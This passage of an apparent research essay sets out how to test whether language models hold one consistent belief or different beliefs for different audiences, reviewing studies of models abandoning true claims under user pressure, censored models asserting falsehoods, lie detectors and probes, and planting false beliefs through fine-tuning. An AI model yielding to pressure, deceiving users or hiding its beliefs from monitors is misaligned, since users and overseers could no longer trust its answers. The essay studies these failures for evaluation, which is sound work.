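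Suppose a language model answers each question with whatever most of its sources say. Most might say that licensing raises prices, and most might say that it doesn't reduce injuries, but only a minority might believe both. The model would then answer yes to each claim separately, but no when asked whether licensing raises prices without reducing injuries. That looks like the failure Hanson describes, even though none of the sources contradicts itself and nobody has pressured the model.

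This can happen often. If 60% of a large group accept each of two unrelated claims, only 36% accept both, so the majority opinions will almost certainly be inconsistent. If 80% accept each claim, 64% accept both, and the inconsistency disappears. List's *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* proves more general results about when the probability of inconsistency approaches one or zero as the group grows. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) considers conclusions that depend on any number of premises. Adding premises makes the problem worse. If 80% of people accept each of five unrelated premises, only 33% accept all five.

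These contradictions would occur mostly on disputed topics, because sources that nearly all agree rarely produce them. Many sensitive topics are also disputed, so the model would seem to have a structured inconsistency even if sensitivity had no effect. The control topics therefore need to be as disputed as the target topics. When to prune roses, which gardeners argue about, might be a suitable control.

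The tester can also check whether the model accepts both a claim and its negation. This mechanism can't produce that result if every source accepts exactly one of the two, because the majority then does the same. Another check is to ask for probabilities instead of yes or no. If the model gives the percentage of sources that accept each claim, its answers will be 60%, 60% and 36%, which are coherent.

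Conditional probabilities are an exception. Suppose a model's sources fall into two equal groups, each holding one of the coherent views below, and the model answers each question with the average of the two groups' answers. As before, "the fact" means that injuries are just as common without licences.

| | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is true | 90% | 10% | 50% |
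| Licensing makes customers safer, if the fact is true | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Licensing makes customers safer, if it is false | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Licensing makes customers safer | 61% | 73% | 67% |

The first three averages imply 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 75%, or 55%, but the average direct answer is 67%, which leaves a residual of 12 points in favour of licensing. The residual arises because the people who accept the awkward fact also think it matters least. This mechanism could produce a residual of up to 50 points, but only if the two groups held completely opposite views with certainty. A residual of 45 points would need sources almost as polarised.

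The tester can remove this effect by asking for the probability that the fact is true *and* licensing makes customers safer, and the probability that the fact is false *and* licensing makes customers safer. In the example, the averages are 27.5% and 39.5%, which add up to 67%. If a model still has a residual on these questions, averaging the same sources can't explain it.

This argument describes only what could happen. No published study seems to have tested it on language models, and models don't literally hold votes. Different people also write about different questions. If economists write most of the text about injury rates and journalists most of the text about whether licensing works, a model that averages its sources for each question could give incoherent answers even to the reworded questions.

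### Yielding to the user

A user can also cause a contradiction by pushing the model until it changes its answer. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested this with five statements that few people seriously dispute: the Earth isn't flat, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models from October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

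The user began by asserting the opposite of one of these statements, then used four kinds of challenge:

- Epistemic: the model only repeats patterns from its training data, so it can't know that the statement is true.
- Relational: the user and the model are partners, and the model should trust the user over anonymous texts.
- Concession exploitation: the model has already admitted some uncertainty, so it should apply the same doubt to this statement.
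- Meta-argumentative: the model is using predictable tricks to avoid committing itself.

None of the challenges offered evidence about the Earth, the Moon or the other subjects. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false statement or explicitly suspended judgment, but not if it only admitted uncertainty.

All eight older models gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough for every one. Some newer models resisted it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, for instance, rejected premises that had worked on earlier models. But Sokol and colleagues report that they eventually made every model give in, usually by getting it to concede that it couldn't verify its own training and then applying that concession to the statement.

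The researchers conclude that the models held their position while they had a rebuttal and abandoned it when they had none. A person might say, "I can't answer your argument, but the Moon landings still happened." No model responded this way when it gave in. But the researchers didn't put people through the same conversations, so we don't know how often people would.

The researchers ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave in even once, so the study doesn't measure how often models give in. If the runs varied independently, a model that gave in a tenth of the time would have a 41% chance of a recorded failure. The results also don't distinguish endorsing a falsehood from suspending judgment. The paper also describes its procedure inconsistently. According to the methods section, each run stopped once the model gave in, but according to a figure caption, every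 conversation continued for 20 turns.

### GPT-5.2 as a friendly persona

Sokol and colleagues reported different results for the newer models in a supplement to an earlier version of the study. GPT-5.2 didn't give in on any of 65 turns across the five statements, while the smaller GPT-5-mini gave in on all five. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also resisted throughout. The later paper may have overcome this resistance because it used longer conversations than the supplement, where 65 turns is only 13 per statement.

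In the supplement, the researchers also gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality through its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. After long pressure about the Moon landings, the model stopped affirming that they had happened. Its reply was that it had no justified estimate and, if forced to give a number, would use 50% to represent withholding an estimate.

Sokol and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5.2's usual resistance is rhetorical and doesn't reflect a stable worldview. One topic and one quoted reply are weak evidence. If beliefs belong to personas, as some philosophers think, the friendly character might also be a different believer. The reply is still a useful warning for testers. Anyone who recorded the 50% as an estimate would calculate a large residual from it, even though the reply included a statement that it wasn't an estimate.

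In the study's arithmetic example, the pressure comes from the user and pushes the model away from the consensus, unlike the pressure on Orwell's Winston. If a model will give up 2 + 2 = 4 under enough pressure, giving up a claim about a sensitive policy under the same pressure doesn't show that the policy is special. Xu and colleagues found that models are more likely to stick to a fact under pressure when their answers about related facts are consistent with it, which suggests that a fair comparison also has to use topics the model knows equally well.

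### Raising the pressure in steps

In *The Epistemic Cost of Preference Optimization*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Atri proposes measuring yielding with a "pressure ladder" and an "evidence toggle". The tester gradually increases the pressure to agree with a preference, gives or withholds evidence, and checks whether the model's answers to related questions stay consistent. Atri ran a pilot to show that the method is feasible, and recommends that papers on logical reasoning report consistency and sensitivity to evidence alongside their usual scores.

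For licensing, a ladder might look like this:

1. The user gives no opinion.
2. The user mentions having always thought that licensing protects people.
3. The user claims to be a safety inspector and is sure of it.
4. The user objects whenever the model disagrees.

The tester would run each step with and without the injury figures, then repeat everything with a user who opposes licensing. If the contradictions come from yielding to the user, the residual should be near zero at the first step, grow at later steps, and change direction when the user changes sides. If Hanson is right, the residual should already lean towards the consensus at the first step. A user who opposes licensing might weaken or reverse that lean, so the first step best distinguishes the two explanations.

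A model that isn't swayed by its user's own claims may still defer to a source that the user cites. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) attributes the same wrong answer to a verified expert source in one prompt and to a user who claims expertise in another. Deferring to sources and agreeing with users "are not interchangeable", in the words of its subtitle, so a tester should vary the cited source and the user's own claims separately.

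Other studies suggest ways to find out why a model follows others. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) varies whether the model is told that its colleagues know something about the task and whether it is told that it will work with them again. If the model follows colleagues even when told they know nothing about the task, it can't be doing so to learn from them. Following them more closely when told it will work with them again would suggest social influence. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) shows the model messages from six peers and varies how many commit to an answer, while the rest say they are unsure. This separates the effect of agreement from the effect of seeing six messages. The paper also varies how many peers have an authority label.

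### Sticking to an answer and overreacting to advice

Even without a taboo, a model may handle disagreement badly, which complicates any test of Hanson's prediction that models keep their main view when someone points out a conflict. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave the models advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final choice. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

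Across all types of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its mind 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice was to choose the other latitude, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. This tendency to stick to a choice after seeing it is called choice-supportive bias. It disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, so the presence of an answer in the conversation wasn't enough to produce it.

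The model also gave opposing advice too much weight. With its first answer hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem required after opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' theorem gives

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as much, it would drop to about 37%, and the model would switch answers.

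Kumaran and colleagues argue that this isn't ordinary sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement. GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to its visible answers, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they say that both biases occur across diverse models, and in reasoning tasks as well as simple factual questions.

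The two biases distort a test of Hanson's prediction in opposite directions. If the model gives its verdict on licensing first and then sees the conflicting injury figures, it may keep the verdict only because the verdict is visible. The tester can hide the verdict, or attribute it to another model, and see whether the model then revises it. Telling the model that two answers conflict is a form of opposing advice, and the model may give in to it too easily. To measure that, the tester can also claim that two answers conflict when they actually agree. If the model revises its verdict as often as it does when the conflict is real, its revisions are little evidence that it recognised the real conflict.

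### Results that count against a consensus explanation

A residual that remains when the model gives its own estimate counts against consensus reporting, especially if that estimate is more extreme than the consensus. For example, the model might estimate that 60% of economists and 55% of the public think licensing makes customers safer, but give the claim a probability of 85% itself, while its answers about injuries imply 30%. The 85% can't be a report of consensus, because the model's estimates of agreement are lower. The model might be turning "most economists say yes" into a confident yes, but its answers about the invented industries would reveal this habit. If it answers about 60% there when 60% of experts agree, the habit doesn't explain the 85%.

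The result is harder to interpret if the model's own estimate matches its report of what experts think. Hanson would expect this, since he thinks models adopt the consensus, but it would also happen if the model didn't follow the instruction and just reported the consensus. The injury forecast can help distinguish these explanations. If the model predicts that injuries will stay at about 20 per 100,000 visits after the state abolishes its licences, its forecast fits the implied 30% better than it fits the conventional view, and its direct answer was probably a report of the consensus. If it predicts a sharp rise, the conventional view has affected a number that the model couldn't have copied from a survey.

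That would still be a consensus explanation if the model deferred to experts in the same way about everything. The gardening questions test this. If the model's forecasts about roses follow the experts just as closely against equally strong evidence, it defers to experts generally, not just on policies. The best evidence against a consensus explanation would be a residual that appears before the user expresses any opinion, affects the model's forecasts as well as its stated estimates, and is clearly larger on policies than on neutral topics that divide people just as much.

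## Testing whether one underlying belief explains the answers

A residual that remains after all of these checks shows that a model's answers are inconsistent, but not why. The model may have one belief about the question and report it inaccurately, or it may have different beliefs in different contexts. If a model has one belief about whether a patient is ill, a single number should predict its answers when someone asks for a probability, offers a bet or asks whether to order a test. If it has one belief for public debates and another for technical work, two numbers, one for each context, should predict its answers better than a single number does.

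### Bets against a model's own estimates

Some evidence seems to favour a split between the probabilities models state and the bets they make. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. After getting a model's probability, the researchers told it the market's probability and asked it to bet. If the model's probability was 60% and the market's was 45.4%, the model should have bet on yes, because yes was underpriced by its own estimate.

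No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its estimate favoured, and the GPT models usually bet on the wrong side. But when the researchers offered bets on a fair coin at distorted prices, every model except Gemma 2 always chose the right side, so most of them understood the task.

The betting prompt asked for a new estimate, though, which can easily fall on the other side of the market's figure. A model that estimates 47% in one conversation and 44% in the next should switch sides if the market is at 45.4%, even though its estimate has barely changed. This can't easily explain the GPT results, because choosing sides at random would be right about half the time. The wording may have contributed, because the Metaculus prompt that Pal and colleagues print includes a worked example of a bet on yes and none of a bet on no, whereas the coin prompt has one of each. A model that copied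 the example would bet on yes too often, and the coin test wouldn't reveal it.

In a second experiment, the models estimated the probability of diabetes for each of 767 patient records, first from some of the measurements and then from all of them. Pal and colleagues compared the second estimate with the one they got by applying Bayes' theorem to the model's other answers. The average squared gap ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers take square roots and describe these as mismatches of about 24% and 50%, but their abstract gives an average difference of up to 30%. Both figures can be right, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. Every model except GPT-4o also predicted the diagnosis less accurately from all the measurements than from only some of them.

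The models often refused to state a probability of diabetes, so Pal and colleagues read it from the network's probabilities for a single letter, T or F, which left no room for reasoning. Another of their experiments shows how much the measurement method can matter. They challenged models' answers to factual questions and checked whether the models defended confident answers more often. For Llama, the correlation between confidence and defending an answer was 0.64 when they measured confidence by sampling many answers, but −0.89 when they used token probabilities, which would suggest that Llama defended its confident answers less often. The researchers accept that poor measurement may have caused some of the inconsistencies they found.

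### What a decision adds to a stated probability

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derived two conditions that a stated probability must meet to count as the belief that guides a model's decisions. They assumed nothing about the model's goals except that those goals depend on the outcome.

The first is sufficiency, meaning that the stated probability includes all the model's information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability of heart disease to each of 100 patients and, in separate sessions, diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If the 30% is sufficient, the disease should be equally common among the 20 and the other 80. If it is more common among the 20, the model's decisions contain information that the 30% leaves out.

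The second condition is monotonicity. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should shift towards the actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The models had to diagnose heart disease, diabetes, children with fevers and crying babies. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't help. The failures were mostly small. Using the decision as well as the stated probability to predict the disease reduced the error by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. Monotonicity held strictly in nine combinations and clearly failed in only one, Llama's decisions about fever.

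A model with one belief can also fail the sufficiency test if its stated probability only roughly measures that belief. Suppose it believes one patient has a 40% chance of being ill and another a 20% chance, but reports 30% for both. It will diagnose the first patient more often, and that patient is more likely to be ill, so the decision adds information beyond the stated probability.

Passing both tests also proves little. As Yamin and colleagues explain, it shows only that the model behaves like some rational decision-maker who holds the stated belief, and a sophisticated model could do that while misreporting its beliefs. They also tested models on the rule of probability behind the licensing residual, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on that rule. A model can therefore act on its stated beliefs even when those beliefs conflict with each other.

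### Inferring one belief from sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder deal with rough readings by refusing to treat any single answer as the belief. They assume that a model has a latent belief about each case, which is a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, and that each answer is noisy evidence of it. For a yes-or-no decision, prompt *j* turns the belief into an answer like this:

log-odds of answering yes = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × (log-odds of *z*), where *b*ⱼ > 0

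Together, *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ set the threshold, which is the value of *z* at which the model answers yes half the time, and *b*ⱼ also sets how sharply the answers change near the threshold. With a threshold of 20% and *b*ⱼ = 2, a model would recommend a kidney test 16% of the time when it believes the chance of disease is 10%, and 94% of the time when it believes the chance is 50%. When a prompt asks for a probability, the answers scatter around *z*.

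The monotonicity constraint requires *b*ⱼ to be positive, so a stronger belief that the patient is ill must make the model more likely to recommend the medical test, whichever prompt it gets. Without some such limit, a single underlying number could explain any set of answers, because its first digit could record the answer to the first prompt, its second digit the answer to the second, and so on. More generally, Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that strange enough beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour, so attributing beliefs is useful only if we assume some standard of rationality.

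Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

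Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice between five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions at four thresholds, each in three equivalent forms. For example, a rational agent who only wants to maximise the expected payoff should treat these three the same:

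- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Accept a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Screen the patient if missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person.

### Predicting the hidden answers

The researchers used about 80% of the cases to estimate *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ for each model and domain. For the remaining cases, they hid all 13 decisions, inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood, and predicted the decisions. They then did the reverse, inferring *z* from the decisions and predicting the answers about likelihood.

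They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the fraction of pairs of cases that the prediction put in the right order, counting only pairs in which the model's answers differed. Guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. The predictions scored much lower for less capable models.

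The predictions also worked for kinds of prompt that had been held back. For example, the researchers could use parameters estimated without the bets to predict how the most capable models would bet, and parameters estimated on Werewolf and the experiments to predict decisions about patients.

Smolin and Wilder then gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one. This should have improved the predictions if a model used one belief for some prompts and another for the rest, but the results were almost identical across all 27 combinations of model and domain. Replacing the simple formula with a more flexible rising curve didn't help either.

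For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This suggests that testers can often just ask a strong model for its probability, at least on subjects like these.

### One belief with several thresholds

A model can have one belief and still give inconsistent answers. Suppose it gives an event a 60% chance, then turns down a bet that would win 2 points if the event happens and lose 1 if it doesn't. At 60%, the bet would gain 0.8 points on average. But if the model accepts bets only when it puts the event's chance above 70%, a single belief of 60% explains both answers.

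Smolin and Wilder found this pattern in weaker models, which often needed a stronger belief to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. These models' thresholds also differed from those in the instructions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, largely lacked these framing effects.

Smolin and Wilder therefore offer a milder interpretation of mismatches like the ones Pal and colleagues found, but they didn't repeat that experiment. Their models reasoned before every answer and never saw a market price, and the strongest were newer than those in the earlier study. Concordance is also a more forgiving measure, since a model can score well by putting cases in the right order even if every stated probability is far too high. The results for sufficiency are easier to compare. When Smolin and Wilder used the belief inferred from all the answers instead of a single stated probability, the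 average relative violation for highly capable models was below 5%. We would expect this if many of the failures in the earlier study came from imprecise measurements of one belief.

### Different reasoning, different beliefs

A model can also reach different beliefs when it reasons about the same case twice. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

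About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before the answer. For example, suppose a model's answers about one patient average 30% after half the pieces of reasoning and 50% after the other half, and the answers after any one piece typically vary by about 10 points around their average. The averages are also 10 points from the overall mean of 40%, so half the variation comes from the reasoning.

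In a follow-up with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, the researchers gave the model all 16 prompts after each piece. Answers after one piece still helped predict answers after another, but answers after the same piece usually predicted each other better, sometimes much better. Instances of a model therefore share much of what they believe but can differ in ways that affect their decisions. The researchers tested only two models, neither among the strongest, and models that reason more reliably may vary less.

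### What the results refute

These findings are strong evidence against the broad claim that a capable model has no settled view and produces a different opinion for each way of asking. They are much weaker evidence about Hanson's claim, because kidney disease and Werewolf are not sensitive topics. The patient profiles did list race, which can be sensitive in medicine, but Smolin and Wilder didn't analyse it separately. A split that occurs only on taboo or politically charged topics remains untested.

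Using the same 16 prompts on political topics wouldn't be enough, because they all ask about the same event and give the same background. The latent-belief test checks whether answers about one claim agree across formats, while the residual checks whether beliefs about different claims are consistent with each other. In the licensing example, a model could have a stable belief about each of the four claims, with one number per claim predicting every answer about it, and still have a residual of 45 points between them.

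The averages could also obscure the rare questions on which a model has two beliefs. If this happened in only 5% of cases, a second number would barely improve the overall predictions.

### Running the comparison on sensitive topics

A test for a split must include prompts from both contexts that supposedly produce different beliefs. For licensing, half the prompts could come from a voter deciding whether to vote to abolish it, and half from an insurer setting premiums for salons. Both sets should give the same figures and ask about the same thing, such as whether licensing reduces injuries per visit. Each set should ask for probabilities, bets and decisions.

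Smolin and Wilder's method needs several hundred cases. A tester could get 400 by writing ten versions of the evidence for each of 40 policies. Because versions of the same policy resemble one another, the tester should hold back whole policies for the final test. The control items would use the same two kinds of prompt on neutral subjects. For example, a club member might ask one set of questions about stretching before a run, and a sports physiologist the other.

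The formula has a weakness that matters here. Because each prompt has its own *a*ⱼ, the formula can absorb a lean that is the same for every claim. Here is an invented example:

| Claim | Consensus | Insurer's prompts | Voter's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing hairdressers makes customers safer | Accepts it | 40% | 60% |
| Licensing electricians makes homes safer | Accepts it | 60% | 77% |
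| Unlicensed tattooists are just as safe | Rejects it | 40% | 23% |

In the first two rows, the voter's odds are 2.25 times the insurer's. If every claim followed that rule, one number would predict both answers, and the test would find no split even though the model leaned towards the consensus whenever it talked to a voter. The third row breaks the rule because the insurer gets 40% for both the hairdressers and the tattooists, while the voter gets 60% for one and 23% for the other, and no rising curve can turn 40% into both. The target items should therefore include claims that the consensus accepts and claims that it rejects. The tester should also estimate *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ on the control items and keep them fixed for the policies.

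The tester then compares two versions of the statistical model. The first assigns each case a single belief, while the second assigns one belief for the voter's prompts and another for the insurer's, and allows the two to be correlated. The second version will always fit the data used to estimate it at least as well as the first, so the tester has to compare their predictions on answers that were not used to estimate either version. If the claim is right, adding the second belief should improve predictions more for policies than for controls, and the voter's belief should be closer to the consensus than the insurer's.

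Even if two numbers explain the answers better than one, that doesn't prove that the model has two beliefs. The second number might measure caution, for example, if the model avoids firm recommendations to voters but gives them to insurers. Its recommendations would then differ between the two contexts but its stated probabilities would not, whereas a split in belief should affect both.

How refusals are handled can also affect this test. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if all 16 answers were in the right format, which removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases. The tester should report how many cases such a rule removes from each group and check whether the result changes when refusals count as a separate kind of answer.

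If a split does appear, the tester can check whether it arises while the model reasons by placing the reasoning the model produced for the insurer before the voter's question and asking for a probability. If the answer moves to the insurer's figure, the voter's prompt probably led the model to reason about different things, such as public opinion instead of injuries. If the answer stays near the consensus despite the injury analysis, the model is failing to use its own reasoning, as Hoffman describes.

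Finding no split is evidence that none exists only if the test can detect one. The tester can check this by running the test on models with planted beliefs.

### Looking for the belief inside the network

Some researchers have tried to bypass a model's answers by using probes, which are small models that read a network's internal activations. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the stability of beliefs with both probes and ordinary prompts. They tested 16 open models on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were true, some were false and some were neither. The last group included statements about fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and statements with made-up names that the models had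 never seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

They first trained a probe to separate the true statements from all the others. Then they retrained it with the made-up statements counted as true, and checked how many true statements the new probe no longer classified as true, which they call retractions. For comparison, they repeated this with the fictional statements counted as true, and then with random numbers that imitated activations.

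In the version with prompts, they put 100 made-up or fictional statements before each question and asked whether a true statement was correct. This table gives retractions as a percentage of all true statements:

| Subject | Probe: made-up | Probe: fictional | Probe: random | Prompt: made-up | Prompt: fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
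| Words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Made-up statements caused the most retractions everywhere, and Dies and colleagues conclude that beliefs are less stable when the surrounding material is unfamiliar. This is another reason to match target and control items for obscurity. But for cities, random numbers disturbed the probe almost as much as made-up statements. The prompts had no similar control, such as 100 ordinary true sentences, so we don't know how much of the 36.3% came from putting any long list before the question.

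The two methods also give different results about which beliefs are fragile. Beliefs about words were the least stable when measured with probes and the most stable when measured with prompts. Dies and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can only retract statements it has accepted, and the models accepted more statements about cities. But even among the statements they had accepted, the models retracted a smaller share for words (53%) than for cities (59%) or medicines (66%).

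In the probe experiment, the researchers changed only the probe's labels, not the network. A retraction there shows that the activations for true statements are close to those for made-up ones, so moving the boundary to include one group affects the other. The retraction doesn't show that the model's beliefs changed.

### Why a probe may not find a belief

The prompts changed what the model was reading, which can alter the activations themselves. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated right answers from wrong ones, starting with basic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it some examples of reversed answers, right and wrong answers switched sides along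 that direction. The direction apparently tracked the answer the model was supposed to give in that context more closely than the true answer, though the two are usually the same.

They then trained a probe that worked both on ordinary days and on opposite day, but it still failed in longer conversations. After a conversation in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god, the probe's readings reversed for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for general science. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell from 77.8% to zero on chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

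That looks like the kind of split this test is meant to find, since one topic changes with the context and the rest do not. But when the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the readings switched back and forth with each speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, not changing its beliefs. Role-playing could also explain a similar reversal between the voter's prompts and the insurer's.

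A probe can also fail because it was trained on a different subject. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the directions separating right from wrong answers differ so much between tasks that a probe trained on one often fails on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports better results for a probe trained on many kinds of truth and falsehood at once, which did well on all of them. But probes trained on narrower sets missed sycophantic lies, more so in chat models than in models trained only to predict text. So if a probe trained on facts about glue disagrees with the model's answers about licensing, the model may be hiding what it believes, or the probe may not work on policies.

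Even on the subjects it was trained on, a probe may be tracking something that usually accompanies truth instead of truth itself. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes that had learned only "true" and "false" confidently assigned one or the other to statements that were neither. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on statements reworded to keep the same meaning, and concludes in its subtitle that they "rely on superficial resemblance". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argued that the methods of the time were unlikely to find beliefs even if models had them.

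Probes have improved since then, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) still concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. The detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on models trained to hide a belief than on models only told to lie.

A tester using a probe should train it on both kinds of prompt and on a wide range of subjects, then compare its readings on policies and controls. If the readings differ between voters and insurers on policies but not on controls, the tester should apply Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" criterion by altering the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers and bets also change.

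## Checking the test on known cases and reaching a verdict

If a tester runs all these checks on a model and finds no contradictions, the model may be coherent, or the test may be too weak to detect them. To find out which, the tester needs to run the same checks on a positive control, a model known to have the inconsistency. If the test finds no contradictions in that model either, its negative results on other models are weak evidence that they are coherent.

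A test that only asks a model whether its last answer was accurate can miss a real inconsistency. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models from Chinese developers that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. When the researchers showed a model its own answers as if another model had written them, it picked out the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. But when they asked Qwen3-VL-8B directly whether its last reply contained anything inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful replies than after false ones.

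### Models trained to deny facts

These models are useful positive controls because the contradiction arose in ordinary products, not in a laboratory. They sometimes answer the sensitive questions correctly, so they have the information. A tester could use the censored subjects as targets and equally obscure, uncensored historical episodes as controls. The test should show that the model makes false claims about the targets and then rejects them.

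This is an easy case, though. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately, so contradictions should be unusually common among them. The models also deny facts outright, whereas Hoffman describes models that work out a conclusion and then fail to build on it, so a test could pass this check and still miss that failure.

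A model that shows the pattern more weakly would be a harder check on the test. One candidate is a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which the researchers left out because it produced falsehoods at a significantly lower rate than R1 itself.

### Planting a false belief

Researchers can also create a known case by training a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to plant 24 false claims, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they described a world where it was true, had a language model write textbooks, news articles and other documents set in that world, and fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of them. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each invented document, because otherwise the model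 brought up the claim in unrelated conversations.

One planted claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, not the usual 350°F. To test whether models would use this belief in other contexts, the researchers gave them tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models generally used their planted claims, unless the claim was blatantly false. Most planted beliefs also survived four turns of argument with another model.

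However, a belief planted this thoroughly is false but doesn't make the model inconsistent. If a model's answers about baking all fit the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they are wrong but coherent. Such a model is a good negative control, a case where the test should find no inconsistency.

A positive control needs a model with a contradiction in a known place, which can result when an attempt to implant a belief only partly works. Slocum and colleagues found two examples. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. And when the researchers edited the network's stored facts directly, they often changed one aspect of a claim without changing the rest.

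The tester still has to confirm that the planted contradiction is there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that checking a planted belief requires much the same methods as checking any other belief. To avoid circular reasoning, the tester can plant the contradiction in a topic where the original model was coherent, such as glue, and confirm it with questions that the main test doesn't use.

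### Planting a belief in one context

The test for a split between contexts needs a model that believes something in one context and not in another. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) came close to building one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, starting each document with a tag that stated the relevant fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and checked whether the model acted on it.

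An answer counted only if the model used the fact without mentioning the tag, since a model that writes "the provided facts state" is following instructions. On simple questions, the original model passed this test 9% of the time. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000.

The belief also has to disappear when the tag is removed. Sutradhar and Roger compared three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the network. All three produced the same level of belief when the tag was present, but only the lowest rate kept belief at the original model's level when the tag was absent. At the other two rates, the model came to believe the fact with or without the tag, which would have made it useless for testing a split.

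A tester could put a false claim about hairdressing injuries in the tag in the voter's prompts and leave the tag empty in the insurer's. Assuming two beliefs should then predict the answers better than assuming one. A closer imitation of the alleged taboo would use a tag that names only the audience, without stating the claim anywhere in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger didn't test that version.

Their planted beliefs gave way under pushback more often than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, so they are better suited to a test without social pressure. The researchers also tried rewarding the model for using the fact without citing the tag. They warn that this may have taught it to stop mentioning the tag without strengthening its belief in the fact, so a tester should probably skip that stage.

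### Controls that should find nothing

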